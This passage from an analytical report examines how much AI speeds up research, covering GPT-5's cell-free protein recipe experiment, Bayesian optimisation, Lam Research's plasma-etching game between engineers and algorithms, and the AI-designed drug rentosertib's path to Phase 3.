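| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the benchmark paper, fuller data, new DNA and better lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for ranking GPT-5's designs |

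Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes for the six steps, slightly more than the rows add up to, and 36,000 for the whole six months. Testing each recipe four times produced almost 150,000 measurements. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, a unit-conversion mistake left every well with only two of the optional ingredients, both sugars.

Each reaction took 20 hours, but a round took a month on average. Even in the last three rounds, which took about 20 days each, the reaction accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the time, so a faster reaction would hardly have shortened the project. The rest of the time had to cover preparing the ingredients, moving dozens of plates through shared machines, and analysing the results.

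### Where the 40 per cent came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein that litre yields. The published figures are enough to work out both quantities.

| | Benchmark | Best new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,533 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $143 | $79 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Yield, grams per litre | 2.4 | 3.04 |
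| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol, not GPT-5, set those amounts. It used lysate at 25 per cent of the mixture, compared with 30 per cent in the benchmark, and a little over half as much DNA. Smith and colleagues used the benchmark's prices wherever they could, so the saving did not come from cheaper suppliers.

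If the benchmark recipe had kept its yield with these smaller amounts, its cost would have fallen to $561 per gram, achieving half of the total saving. The cheaper mix of other ingredients would then bring the cost to $535, and the higher yield would bring it to $422. But Olsen and colleagues found the benchmark recipe sensitive to the amount of lysate, so its yield might have dropped. Some of the first half of the saving may therefore be due to GPT-5's recipe, which worked well with the smaller amounts.

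It is also unclear what caused the higher yield. Smith and colleagues took the benchmark's yield from the published paper instead of preparing the recipe with their own lysate and DNA. When three laboratories prepared Olsen's recipe independently, their yields agreed to within about 9 per cent, so ordinary differences between laboratories probably do not explain the 27 per cent gain. But Ginkgo had improved its lysate and changed its DNA after Step 2, and these changes might have raised the benchmark's yield too.

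GPT-5 contributed useful ideas. Before it had access to the benchmark paper, it proposed ribose, phosphate and a cheaper form of nucleotide, all of which Olsen's group had found important. It also concluded from the data, among other things, that spermidine, a cheap additive, raises the yield. In Step 5 the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without it. However, GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues call such conclusions plausible but say they need further tests.

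The largest improvement came in Step 3, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, analysis software and the benchmark paper. The new DNA and better lysate arrived in the same round, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

Yields in the plates used for the search also predicted the final result imperfectly. Smith and colleagues measured the $422 recipe in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre there and 0.29 in the plates. Of the six best recipes they list, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in plates, and the one with the highest yield in plates was the fifth cheapest in tubes. These six had already been selected, so they are weak evidence about the other 29,000. But if the plates rank the best recipes poorly, testing more recipes in plates will not find the one that is best in tubes.

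The recipes may not suit every protein either. When the team tried one on twelve other proteins, it detected nine, and only six reached amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

### The comparison that is missing

Smith and colleagues did not run the same robots with recipes chosen at random or by a standard algorithm. In Steps 3 and 4, GPT-5's valid designs went to the robots unranked, which is all they mean by labelling the selection "random". In Steps 0 to 2, another language model had ranked the designs, and good recipes came from designs with both high and low scores.

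A fair comparison could have used just 12 of the 128 plates in the last step to test 936 random recipes with the same lysate, DNA and ingredients. Without such a test, the experiment cannot separate the value of GPT-5's choices from the value of testing so many recipes.

Olsen's group tested one twenty-fourth as many recipes and reduced the cost of the chemicals about fifteenfold. The two campaigns aren't directly comparable, because chemicals made up most of the cost of many earlier recipes but less than a tenth of the cost of GPT-5's benchmark, which left Olsen's group more to save. Still, the group's results show that people and simpler software could make large gains with few tests. Smith and colleagues believe that work on their scale would not have been possible without a laboratory driven by a language model. Ordinary software can also design thousands of recipes for robots, although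 it could not have suggested buying ribose.

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, which develops AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that intelligence, not throughput, limits most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. OpenAI and Ginkgo increased both at once, so their result cannot show which one limits discovery.

### How Bayesian optimisation works

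Bayesian optimisation is the obvious standard algorithm for the missing comparison. After a few initial tests, its statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts a result, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, for every untested setting. The uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

A rule then uses both numbers to pick the next test. One common rule chooses the setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting a result that does not beat it as zero. If the best result so far is b,

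EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. A setting can score well because its predicted result is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

Suppose a chemist adjusts the amount of one ingredient. Before any tests, the model predicts a yield of 1,000 milligrams per litre at every setting, give or take 500. The chemist then measures a yield of 1,000 with 4 units of the ingredient, followed by 1,400 with 12 units. For simplicity, the example ignores measurement error and considers only four further settings.

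| Amount of ingredient | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,214 | 297 | 48 |
| 13 | 1,391 | 120 | 43 |
| 16 | 1,247 | 396 | 93 |
| 20 | 1,055 | 495 | 71 |

For 16 units the calculation is (1,247 − 1,400) × 0.349 + 396 × 0.370 = 93. The rule selects 16 even though the model predicts a higher yield at 13, because 13 is so close to 12 that the yield there could hardly be much above 1,400.

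Suppose the test at 16 units gives 1,600. The chemist adds this result and refits the model, which changes the predictions everywhere.

| Amount of ingredient | New prediction | New uncertainty | Expected improvement over 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,104 | 270 | 4 |
| 13 | 1,483 | 62 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 369 | 55 |

The next test is at 20 units. The cycle continues until the expected improvement is too small to justify another experiment, or the money runs out.

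### Language models against Bayesian optimisation

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that the cell-free experiment lacks, though on a much simpler problem. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target colour, measured as the light absorbed at three wavelengths. Bayesian optimisation and an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5 each had 48 attempts at three targets. The agent was not told that the problem was about colour.

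| Target | Tests needed by Bayesian optimisation | Tests needed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent beat the Bayesian method on all three targets, but much of its lead may have come from how it started. The Bayesian runs began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent first tested an equal mixture of all four liquids, then each liquid alone, and fitted curves to the results. On the first two targets, the agent needed 11 fewer tests, which is about the number of random mixtures the Bayesian runs started with. Each method also had only one run per target, so luck could account for part of the difference.

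Results are less favourable on harder problems. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading language models with statistical methods on seven sets of past experiments, including protein engineering and catalysis. The models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven, but no version decisively beat even the average statistical method across all seven. Knowing the chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of tests on average, but sometimes made the results worse.

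In their written reasoning, the models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of cases, but they mostly chose candidates close to those already tested. They also changed their estimates too much after each new result. An earlier study, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), found that language models did no worse when given shuffled results instead of the true ones, which suggests the opposite fault, that they were not learning from the experiments at all.

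*Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) proposes letting a language model choose the experiments when very few can be run, when measurements contain almost no noise, or when the model's first proposal is already close to the best. The colour-matching task fits the first two conditions reasonably well. The cell-free work involved a huge number of experiments and noisy measurements, so a statistical optimiser should do comparatively well there. From Step 3, however, GPT-5 could run analysis software, so it did not rely only on its own reading of the data.

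### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Two numbers summarise comparisons like these. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the tested method needs:

AF = n(reference) / n(tested).

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

EF = y(tested) / y(reference).

If random choice needs 60 experiments to reach 2 grams per litre and Bayesian optimisation needs 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If random choice has reached 1.6 grams per litre after 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 2/1.6, or 1.25. Neither factor measures how long an experiment takes.

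*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 such comparisons. Acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Only about 40 per cent of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories first examined for the review had tried to measure performance against an alternative. Laboratories may be more willing to publish comparisons that go well, in which case the true median would be lower.

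Of the 33 acceleration factors the review lists, only seven come from physical tests of both methods being compared. The others come from replaying old data or from computer models. The largest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search for metal films, in which an algorithm did as well with 100 tests as random selection did with 10,000.

The values also depend on the reference method. Most studies compared their algorithm with random choice, which no competent chemist would use. The only listed value for Bayesian optimisation compared with people is 1.3, for a problem with one variable. In another study that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 chemists and an optimiser each adjusted the conditions of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments,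 which none of the chemists did.

The acceleration factor for the same experiment can vary with the choice of target. In one search for tough plastic structures, it was 18 with one target and 56 with another, because a random or grid search takes so long to find the last small improvements.

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that acceleration tends to increase with the number of adjustable variables. This makes sense because adding variables spreads random tests more thinly. However, grouping their 33 values shows a weaker pattern.

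| Adjustable variables | Number of values | Median acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4 to 100 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 | 2 to 61 |

Searches with four or more variables gained more than those with three or fewer, but the gains show no sign of rising further above four. The studies used different problems and reference methods, which could hide a real trend or create a false one.

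The enhancement factor usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because a long enough random search also finds good results. Where researchers compared the measured property itself, the factor stayed between 1 and 2. The best cell-free recipes drew on about twenty adjustable ingredients, which would put the peak at 200 to 400 tests. GPT-5's 29,527 recipes far exceeded that number, so choosing them carefully should matter less. This is an extrapolation, since none of the listed acceleration factors involved more than ten variables, but it is another reason to compare GPT-5's recipes with randomly chosen ones.

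### When the two savings multiply

Choosing experiments better reduces how many a search needs, while robots reduce the time each one takes. If a laboratory runs experiments one after another, spending time p preparing each sample and m measuring it, and robots make the preparation s times faster, then

overall speed-up = AF × (p + m)/(p/s + m).

When the measurement takes almost no time, this is AF × s. As m grows, the second part of the formula shrinks towards 1 and the robots add less and less speed, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

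Suppose a random search needs 600 experiments and a guided one needs 100. Preparing a sample takes ten hours by hand or one hour by robot.

| Measurement | Random search by hand | Guided search with robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost instant | 6,000 hours | 100 hours | 60 |
| Ten hours | 12,000 hours | 1,100 hours | 11 |
| One-hour substitute, then the ten-hour test on the best ten | 12,000 hours | 300 hours | 40 |

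The sixfold and tenfold savings multiply to a 60-fold saving if the measurement is instant. A ten-hour measurement reduces the combined saving to 11-fold, even though the robots are just as fast.

A laboratory can also run slow measurements in parallel, but then the software has to choose many experiments before it sees any results, which may lower the acceleration factor. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that whether ten parallel tests cost less than ten in sequence depends on the delay before a result, set-up, cleaning and plate capacity. The cell-free experiment relied heavily on parallel testing, averaging nearly 5,000 recipes per round. The 20-hour reaction was therefore no obstacle, but GPT-5 could use one round's results to design the next only five times.

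Another approach, shown in the last row of the table, is to replace most of the slow measurements with a quick substitute. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* proposes doing this for 3D-printed metals, using an AI agent that would also try to reduce the number of rounds. A hardness test, which presses a small point into the metal, is quick and can predict tensile strength within one family of alloys. When the prediction is uncertain, the software would order the full strength test. Hidden pores can make a part break early without affecting its hardness, so the hardness test would be misleading for porous samples. The plan has not yet produced results.

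*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that a substitute for a full measurement is worth using only if it takes fewer resources and is still informative about that measurement. Attia and colleagues searched for ways to charge batteries quickly without wearing them out. A single battery can take months to wear out, so they used early predictions of battery life as a substitute. With Bayesian optimisation choosing the charging patterns, they screened 224 patterns in 16 days, then checked the results with further tests.

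## Plasma etching: engineers and algorithms tuning a chip-making step

GPT-5 could test almost 5,000 recipes in a round partly because each one filled only a small well on a plastic plate. Engineers developing a chip-making process pay more than $1,000 per test, so they usually try only about a hundred recipes. In 2023 the equipment maker Lam Research compared engineers with algorithms under these conditions, using a simulated wafer to give them all the same problem.

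### What an etching recipe controls

Chip makers build circuits in layers on a silicon wafer and use plasma etching to cut holes and trenches in those layers. They first cover the wafer with a mask that has openings where the holes should go. Radio-frequency power then turns low-pressure gas in a chamber into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive fragments of molecules. The ions strike the wafer from above, and the fragments react with silicon dioxide that the mask leaves exposed, forming gases that pumps remove.

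Some fragments also leave a Teflon-like film that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. Too little film lets the hole widen and the mask wear away, but too much stops the etching. Adding oxygen thins the film, which can correct an excess but can also leave too little.

A recipe is the full set of machine settings. Lam's task had 11 settings: pressure, two powers, five gas flows, temperature, and two for how the power pulses. If each could take 20 values, there would be 20¹¹ possible recipes, or about 200 trillion. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* gives the number as more than 100 trillion. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), a talk by a Lam executive, puts it near Avogadro's number, about 6 × 10²³. The number of recipes depends on how finely one divides each range, but no laboratory could test a meaningful share of them.

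### Why data are scarce

The cost of a test covers the wafer, time on the machine and electron microscopy. To see the shape of a deep hole, technicians have to destroy part of the wafer and image the exposed section. Gottscho's slides give 12 to 120 hours for the microscopy, so measurement takes most of the cycle time.

Old results are also of limited use. Keren Kanarik, who led the Lam study, told Philip Alsop in Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023) that the same recipe would probably give a different result three years later because of unrecorded conditions. Each new stack of materials or new machine also needs its own tuning, so even a company with decades of records may have few results close to the recipe it needs.

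### The competition

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into a game. Players submitted batches of recipes for etching a deep hole about 200 nanometres wide in silicon dioxide, and a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of each hole. A recipe won only if it met all six targets. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets as follows.

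| Measurement | Target |
|---|---|
| Depth of the hole | 2,250 to 2,750 nm |
| Etching speed | over 100 nm per minute |
| Mask remaining, from 750 nm at the start | over 350 nm |
| Width at the top | 190 to 210 nm |
| Greatest width | 190 to 210 nm |
| Difference between top and bottom widths | at most 15 nm either way |

Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch another $1,000, based on Lam's actual costs. The players included three senior engineers with more than seven years of experience, three junior engineers with less than one, and three people with no relevant experience. Three versions of Bayesian optimisation also played, 100 times each. They had no prior information about etching and started with 32 random recipes spread across the permitted ranges.

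| Player | Cost to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Best senior engineer | $105,000 |
| Junior engineers | About twice the senior engineers' cost for the same progress |
| Algorithms alone | More than $105,000 in 287 of 300 runs |
| Best senior engineer, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median of 100 runs) |

Kanarik and colleagues stopped most of the algorithms' runs once each had cost as much as the best engineer's. They let one continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

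The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, so each recipe cost $2,000 including the batch charge. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, or $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also could not use the pictures. But these handicaps are too small to explain a sevenfold difference in cost.

### Why the algorithms started badly

Dividing each of the 11 ranges in half creates 2¹¹, or 2,048, regions, and the 32 starting recipes could reach at most 1.6 per cent of them. Bayesian optimisation tends to explore the untested regions, but an engineer knows that many of them are hopeless. For example, the permitted ranges for both powers included zero, and a recipe with no power produces no plasma.

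Kanarik and colleagues estimated that a random recipe had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting all the targets. This estimate is very rough because it corresponds to about one success in 35,000 samples. Within narrower ranges chosen by the expert, the chance was 0.27 per cent, about 90 times as high.

Gu and colleagues also list the expert's ranges. The expert fixed the pulse frequency and, for example, narrowed the pressure range from 5–120 millitorr to 12–30. The ranges for the ten settings that could still vary cover about one part in 30,000 of the original space. If all the winning recipes had been inside those ranges, the chance of success should have risen far more than 90-fold. The expert probably excluded most of the winning recipes, but this did little harm because the search needed to find only one.

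### When to hand over

The engineers improved quickly at first, then slowed as they approached the target. They changed only one or two settings in 95 per cent of their recipes. This makes it easier to see what each change does, but near the target a change that corrects one measurement often spoils another. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that at this stage even experienced engineers seemed to be "shooting in the dark", much like the novices.

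The algorithms changed many settings at once, which worked better near the target. Kanarik and colleagues therefore gave an algorithm the best engineer's results up to one of five points, labelled A to E, along with the narrower ranges. The algorithm then chose every later recipe without help.

At point A, the earliest, the three algorithms beat the engineer's cost of $105,000 in 20, 43 and 42 per cent of runs. The cost fell as the algorithms received more of the engineer's results, and was lowest at point C. There the best algorithm had a median cost of $52,000, and Gottscho reports that it beat the engineer in 99 per cent of runs. After point C the cost rose again, because each further batch of four recipes added $5,000 and the engineer's late choices gave the algorithm little useful information.

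The researchers found the best point for engineers to hand over to an algorithm only afterwards, and it may differ for another process. Kanarik says a fairly wide range of handover points still saved money, so precise timing may not be essential. Algorithms generally did better when a senior engineer had started the tuning, though one junior engineer's start worked just as well.

### Half the cost, but perhaps not half the time

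Kanarik suggested that halving the cost would roughly halve the time. This holds if the time depends on the number of recipes, but it may depend more on the number of batches.

Gu and colleagues report that the engineer tested 84 recipes in total. At the game's prices of $1,000 per recipe and $1,000 per batch, the engineer's total cost of $105,000 implies 21 batches. Suppose the engineer instead hands over to the algorithm after four batches of four recipes, having spent $20,000. The algorithm can then test 16 more recipes, one at a time, before the total reaches $52,000. Together they would test only 32 recipes, but in 20 batches, almost as many as the engineer's 21. If each batch waits several days for microscopy, the project would take nearly as long as it did with the engineer alone.

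An algorithm that chose four recipes at once could reduce the number of batches, though it would choose them with less information. Faster measurement would help both engineers and algorithms. In his slides, Gottscho proposes measuring the hole's shape during processing, which Lam says could shorten the cycle by a factor of 100. The slides include no test of this.

### One simulated step

The simulator is a weaker test of the method than real wafers would be. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted it until it reproduced real results qualitatively, and the simulator's measurements varied by only about 2 nanometres from run to run. Real machines drift and wafers differ, which could mislead an algorithm that relies on small differences between tests. The $105,000 benchmark also comes from a single run by one engineer, who may have been lucky or unlucky.

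The game covered only one hole in one step, while a production recipe has to work across the whole wafer. Making a chip takes up to 1,000 tool steps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab*, and about half of them use plasma. If 500 steps each needed as much tuning as this one, saving $53,000 on each would save about $26 million. The real saving would be smaller, because many steps are easier or reuse an existing recipe.

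### Months in the factory

Engineers can cut open a test wafer soon after etching to inspect the holes, but a hole that looks right does not guarantee a working circuit. They can fully test the circuits only when the later layers and wiring are in place. Making a wafer can take months even when no single step is slow. If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps and each takes an assumed average of two hours, including the wait for a machine, it spends about 83 days in the factory.

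At 83 days per round, engineers could use the final test to improve a process only about four times a year. They can split a group of wafers among several recipes to try them at once, but this doesn't shorten the wait. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* that wafer experiments, measurement and long qualification tests now dominate the development of the most advanced chips. They want engineers to explore with models and use real wafers mainly to check the results.

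A late test result can also be hard to trace to its cause. Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs* describes a factory where too many chips were failing. The software company PDF Solutions narrowed the problem to ten steps, then used machine learning on readings from thousands of sensors per machine. It traced the failures to one etching machine, where someone had fitted a rubber seal incorrectly and gas was leaking in. Software can speed up such an investigation, but this one could start only after the chips had failed.

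### How good the simulators are

Gottscho's slides compare a real test with a simulated one, and with a neural network that imitates the simulator.

| | Cost per recipe | Time per recipe | Cost to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real etch | $1,000 | Half a day | Over $1 million for the machine |
| Simulator | $0.11 | 8 minutes | About $100,000 of programming |
| Neural network | $0.0000003 | 0.0013 seconds | $30,000 of simulations |

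If the simulator matched a real machine exactly, engineers would hardly need experiments. Random search has a 0.003 per cent chance of success on each try, so it takes about 33,000 tries on average to find a winning recipe. These would cost less than $4,000 on the simulator, and the neural network would finish them in under a minute. Engineers still run real tests at $1,000 each because the simulator's best recipe may not work on a real wafer, so the value of simulated tests depends on how well they predict real results.

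Recent research has therefore tried to correct simulators with a few real measurements. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Bosch etching, which is named after the company Robert Bosch and alternates etching with depositing a protective film. They adjusted a simulator's hidden physical constants until its output matched a few measured holes, then used it to predict the depth and wall angle of others. A language model suggested values for the constants early on, when there were few simulations to learn from. Lam's algorithms, which had no knowledge of etching, did worst at this early stage.

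Jia and colleagues tested their predictions against measurements, but only for different hole widths and numbers of cycles within the same recipe. They fitted the constants separately for each of the two recipes they studied. The results do not show whether the simulator could predict the effect of a new pressure or gas flow, as an engineer designing a recipe would need it to.

### Learning from 34 real etches

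*Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (2026), a study funded by Samsung, shows how little data a real project may have. It used 34 etching experiments with 17 adjustable settings, or two experiments per setting. Engineers supplied what they knew about the direction of each effect, such as whether raising a setting widens or narrows the hole. The researchers built models that fitted the data and followed these rules, then tested them on experiments left out of the fitting.

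Predictions improved for three of the five measurements, including the most important, the variation in a hole's width, where the average error fell from 41 to 32 per cent. The paper calls the other two "comparable", but their average percentage errors rose from 17 to 39 per cent and from 9 to 45 per cent. Their errors in absolute units rose much less, by 3 and 19 per cent. Expert knowledge helped on balance, but an error of 32 per cent is too large for predictions to replace a test when the tolerances are a few per cent.

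Simpler processes need less data than an etch with 17 interacting settings. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) studies a method of coating deep holes in which each reaction stops by itself once it has covered the surface. When one such reaction and one competing process dominate, the model needs only two experiments to predict the necessary exposure time to within 5 per cent.

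### Recipes in five attempts

Gu and colleagues, including a researcher at Lam, report a method that found an etching recipe in five attempts. They compare this with 84 attempts for the senior engineer and at least 20 for Lam's combination of engineer and algorithm. They train one neural network to imitate the etching machine and a second to find the settings that would produce a desired result. They train the second network using the first, then use it to make the five attempts on the "machine".

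The comparison is much less favourable than it looks, because the five attempts leave out the data used to train the first network. The machine was also a computer model, and Gu and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the Lam paper instead of running them all on the same task. Their winning hole has an impossible shape, with a greatest width of 198.5 nanometres but a width at the top of 198.8. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that the model had not fully learned the geometry of a hole. The study shows that practising on a model can save later attempts, but it doesn't show that five real wafers would be enough.

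AI agents can also edit recipes that are more than lists of numbers. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model process manuals, tools for analysing a chip's layout and ten runs of commercial software per case. The model develops instructions for correcting the masks that print a chip's pattern. In this task, ordinary Bayesian optimisation can tune only the settings that someone has chosen in advance. The test results come from the software, so they do not show how the corrected patterns would print on a wafer.

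### What companies say about their factories

Companies report larger gains but publish less evidence for them. Kanarik said in 2023 that Lam was already combining engineers and algorithms on real processes "with good results", but gave no figures. In October 2026, Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* presented a calibrated simulation of memory-chip manufacturing as a way to find the causes of faulty chips with fewer wafer experiments.

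Sandbox Semiconductor, which sells software for building process models, says its customers have developed etching processes up to eight times faster. It starts with 10 to 50 wafer runs and fits a physical model to the results. The eightfold figure is the best case, and the company does not say what methods the customers used before. Applied Materials, an equipment maker, says its AIx system is "designed to" double the speed of process research, which is a goal rather than a measured result. Semiconductor Engineering reports both claims.

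According to 快科技's *一年省下超5000万元！英特尔晶圆厂用上AI智能体* (2026), Intel's AI agents detect early signs of trouble in its factories' utility equipment 30 per cent faster, and one application saves about $7.5 million a year. Fewer breakdowns may keep wafers moving, but the agents do not choose etching recipes or reduce the number of tests a new recipe needs.

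## Rentosertib: an AI-designed drug in clinical trials

An engineer who tries a poor etching recipe loses a wafer and a few days, but a company that takes a poor drug into human trials may need years to find out. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, is a good case for measuring how much of that time AI can save. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule, and the drug has now reached Phase 3.

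### How AI chose the target

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually turns lung tissue into scar tissue, and doctors do not know why it starts. Without treatment, half of patients die within two to three years. The drugs nintedanib and pirfenidone, which the FDA approved in 2014, slow the disease but do not reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico looked for a new target. Its software, PandaOmics, analysed gene activity and other measurements from patients' tissue, mapped how the proteins involved affect one another, and searched papers, grant applications and trial records. Each method produced a ranked list of genes. The researchers limited the search to kinases, which are enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them, and to receptors with the same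 function. After they also filtered for proteins that a small molecule could block and that were relatively new as targets, a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

The researchers had checked the ranking method by training it on data from before a certain date and testing whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This shows that the software can predict which targets companies will pursue, but companies pursue many targets that fail in patients.

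Earlier papers had linked the protein TNIK to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring, and an older TNIK blocker had suppressed a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. But nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF. The software's contribution was to pick it out from many proteins with some connection to the disease.

### From a pocket to a molecule

Other researchers had already published crystal structures of TNIK with two earlier inhibitors attached, so Insilico did not have to measure or predict the protein's shape. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK normally binds its fuel, ATP. The researchers set it to favour molecules that also reached into a cavity at the back of the pocket, which the two earlier inhibitors had left empty. Chemists then made and tested the most promising designs.

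The first rounds produced strong inhibitors that would have made poor drugs. Liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they hardly dissolved in water, and they interfered with enzymes that the body uses to clear other medicines. Further rounds of design and testing corrected these faults and led to rentosertib. Insilico reports that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in a typical programme (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

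Rentosertib reduced signs of scarring in cells from three IPF patients and three healthy donors. In mice with chemically damaged lungs, it cut the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three quarters at higher doses. Nintedanib did about as well in the same test, although it only slows the disease in people. The test therefore gave little indication of how much rentosertib would help patients.

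### Eighteen months against whose norm?

Ren and colleagues report that it took roughly 18 months to go from starting the target search to choosing a drug candidate. Insilico Medicine reports an average of 12 to 18 months for 22 candidates chosen between 2021 and 2024, compared with a "typical" 2.5 to 4 years in traditional drug discovery.

Insilico supplied both figures in this comparison. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* repeats them from an industry survey report, so it does not independently confirm them. The review article *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives a norm of three to five years instead. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution because the 18-month figure is self-reported.

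By these norms, Insilico saved between one and three and a half years. The average for the 22 candidates also leaves out any projects that never produced a candidate. Still, even one year is a real saving, and the small number of molecules suggests that it came from choosing better designs rather than testing more of them.

### The first people to take it

Human testing began with a Phase 0 trial registered in 2021. Healthy volunteers received 100 micrograms, too little to have a medical effect, so that researchers could measure how the body handled the drug. A Phase 1 trial in New Zealand then tested larger doses in 78 healthy volunteers, and a separate one in China gave similar results. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that Insilico finished these first trials 30 months after it began looking for a target.

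In Phase 2a, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The trial mainly tested safety, and its main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 |
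| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 |

Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6). The 98.4 millilitres is the change from the patients' own starting point, although *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes it as a gain over placebo.

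The difference between the two groups was about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true difference anywhere from 10 millilitres in the placebo's favour to 250 in the drug's, so the drug may have had no effect. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three drug groups, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate a benefit. But lung function improved more at higher doses, and blood proteins associated with scarring fell in the high-dose group, as they should if the drug works.

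Safety is also uncertain. The overall rate of side effects was similar in all four groups, and Insilico Medicine calls serious side effects rare. But AJMC reported that seven of the 18 patients on the most effective dose had a serious adverse event of some kind, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, who led the trial, said the groups were small and larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

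### Phase 3 and the dates so far

Companies often run a larger Phase 2b trial at this point to settle the dose. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip it in China and go straight to Phase 3. This saves time, but Insilico must now use the Phase 3 trial to settle questions that it might have settled more cheaply in Phase 2b. The Phase 3 trial is expected to enrol 320 patients, who will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026.

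| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | 2019 or 2020 (estimated from later dates) |
| Candidate chosen | about 18 months later |
| First human dose | 2021 or early 2022 |
| Phase 2a begins in China | April 2023 |
| Phase 2a results published | June 2025 |
| First Phase 3 patient | September 2026 |

GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* gives the start date of Phase 2a. The first Phase 3 dose came 41 months later, although each Phase 2a patient took the drug for less than three months. The rest of the time must have been spent finding patients, analysing the results, and planning, funding and getting permission for the next trial.

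Rentosertib went from the start of the project to its first human dose in about two years, and took nearly five more to reach its first Phase 3 patient. The rest of the recruitment, the year of treatment and the regulators' review are still to come.

### How long drugs usually take

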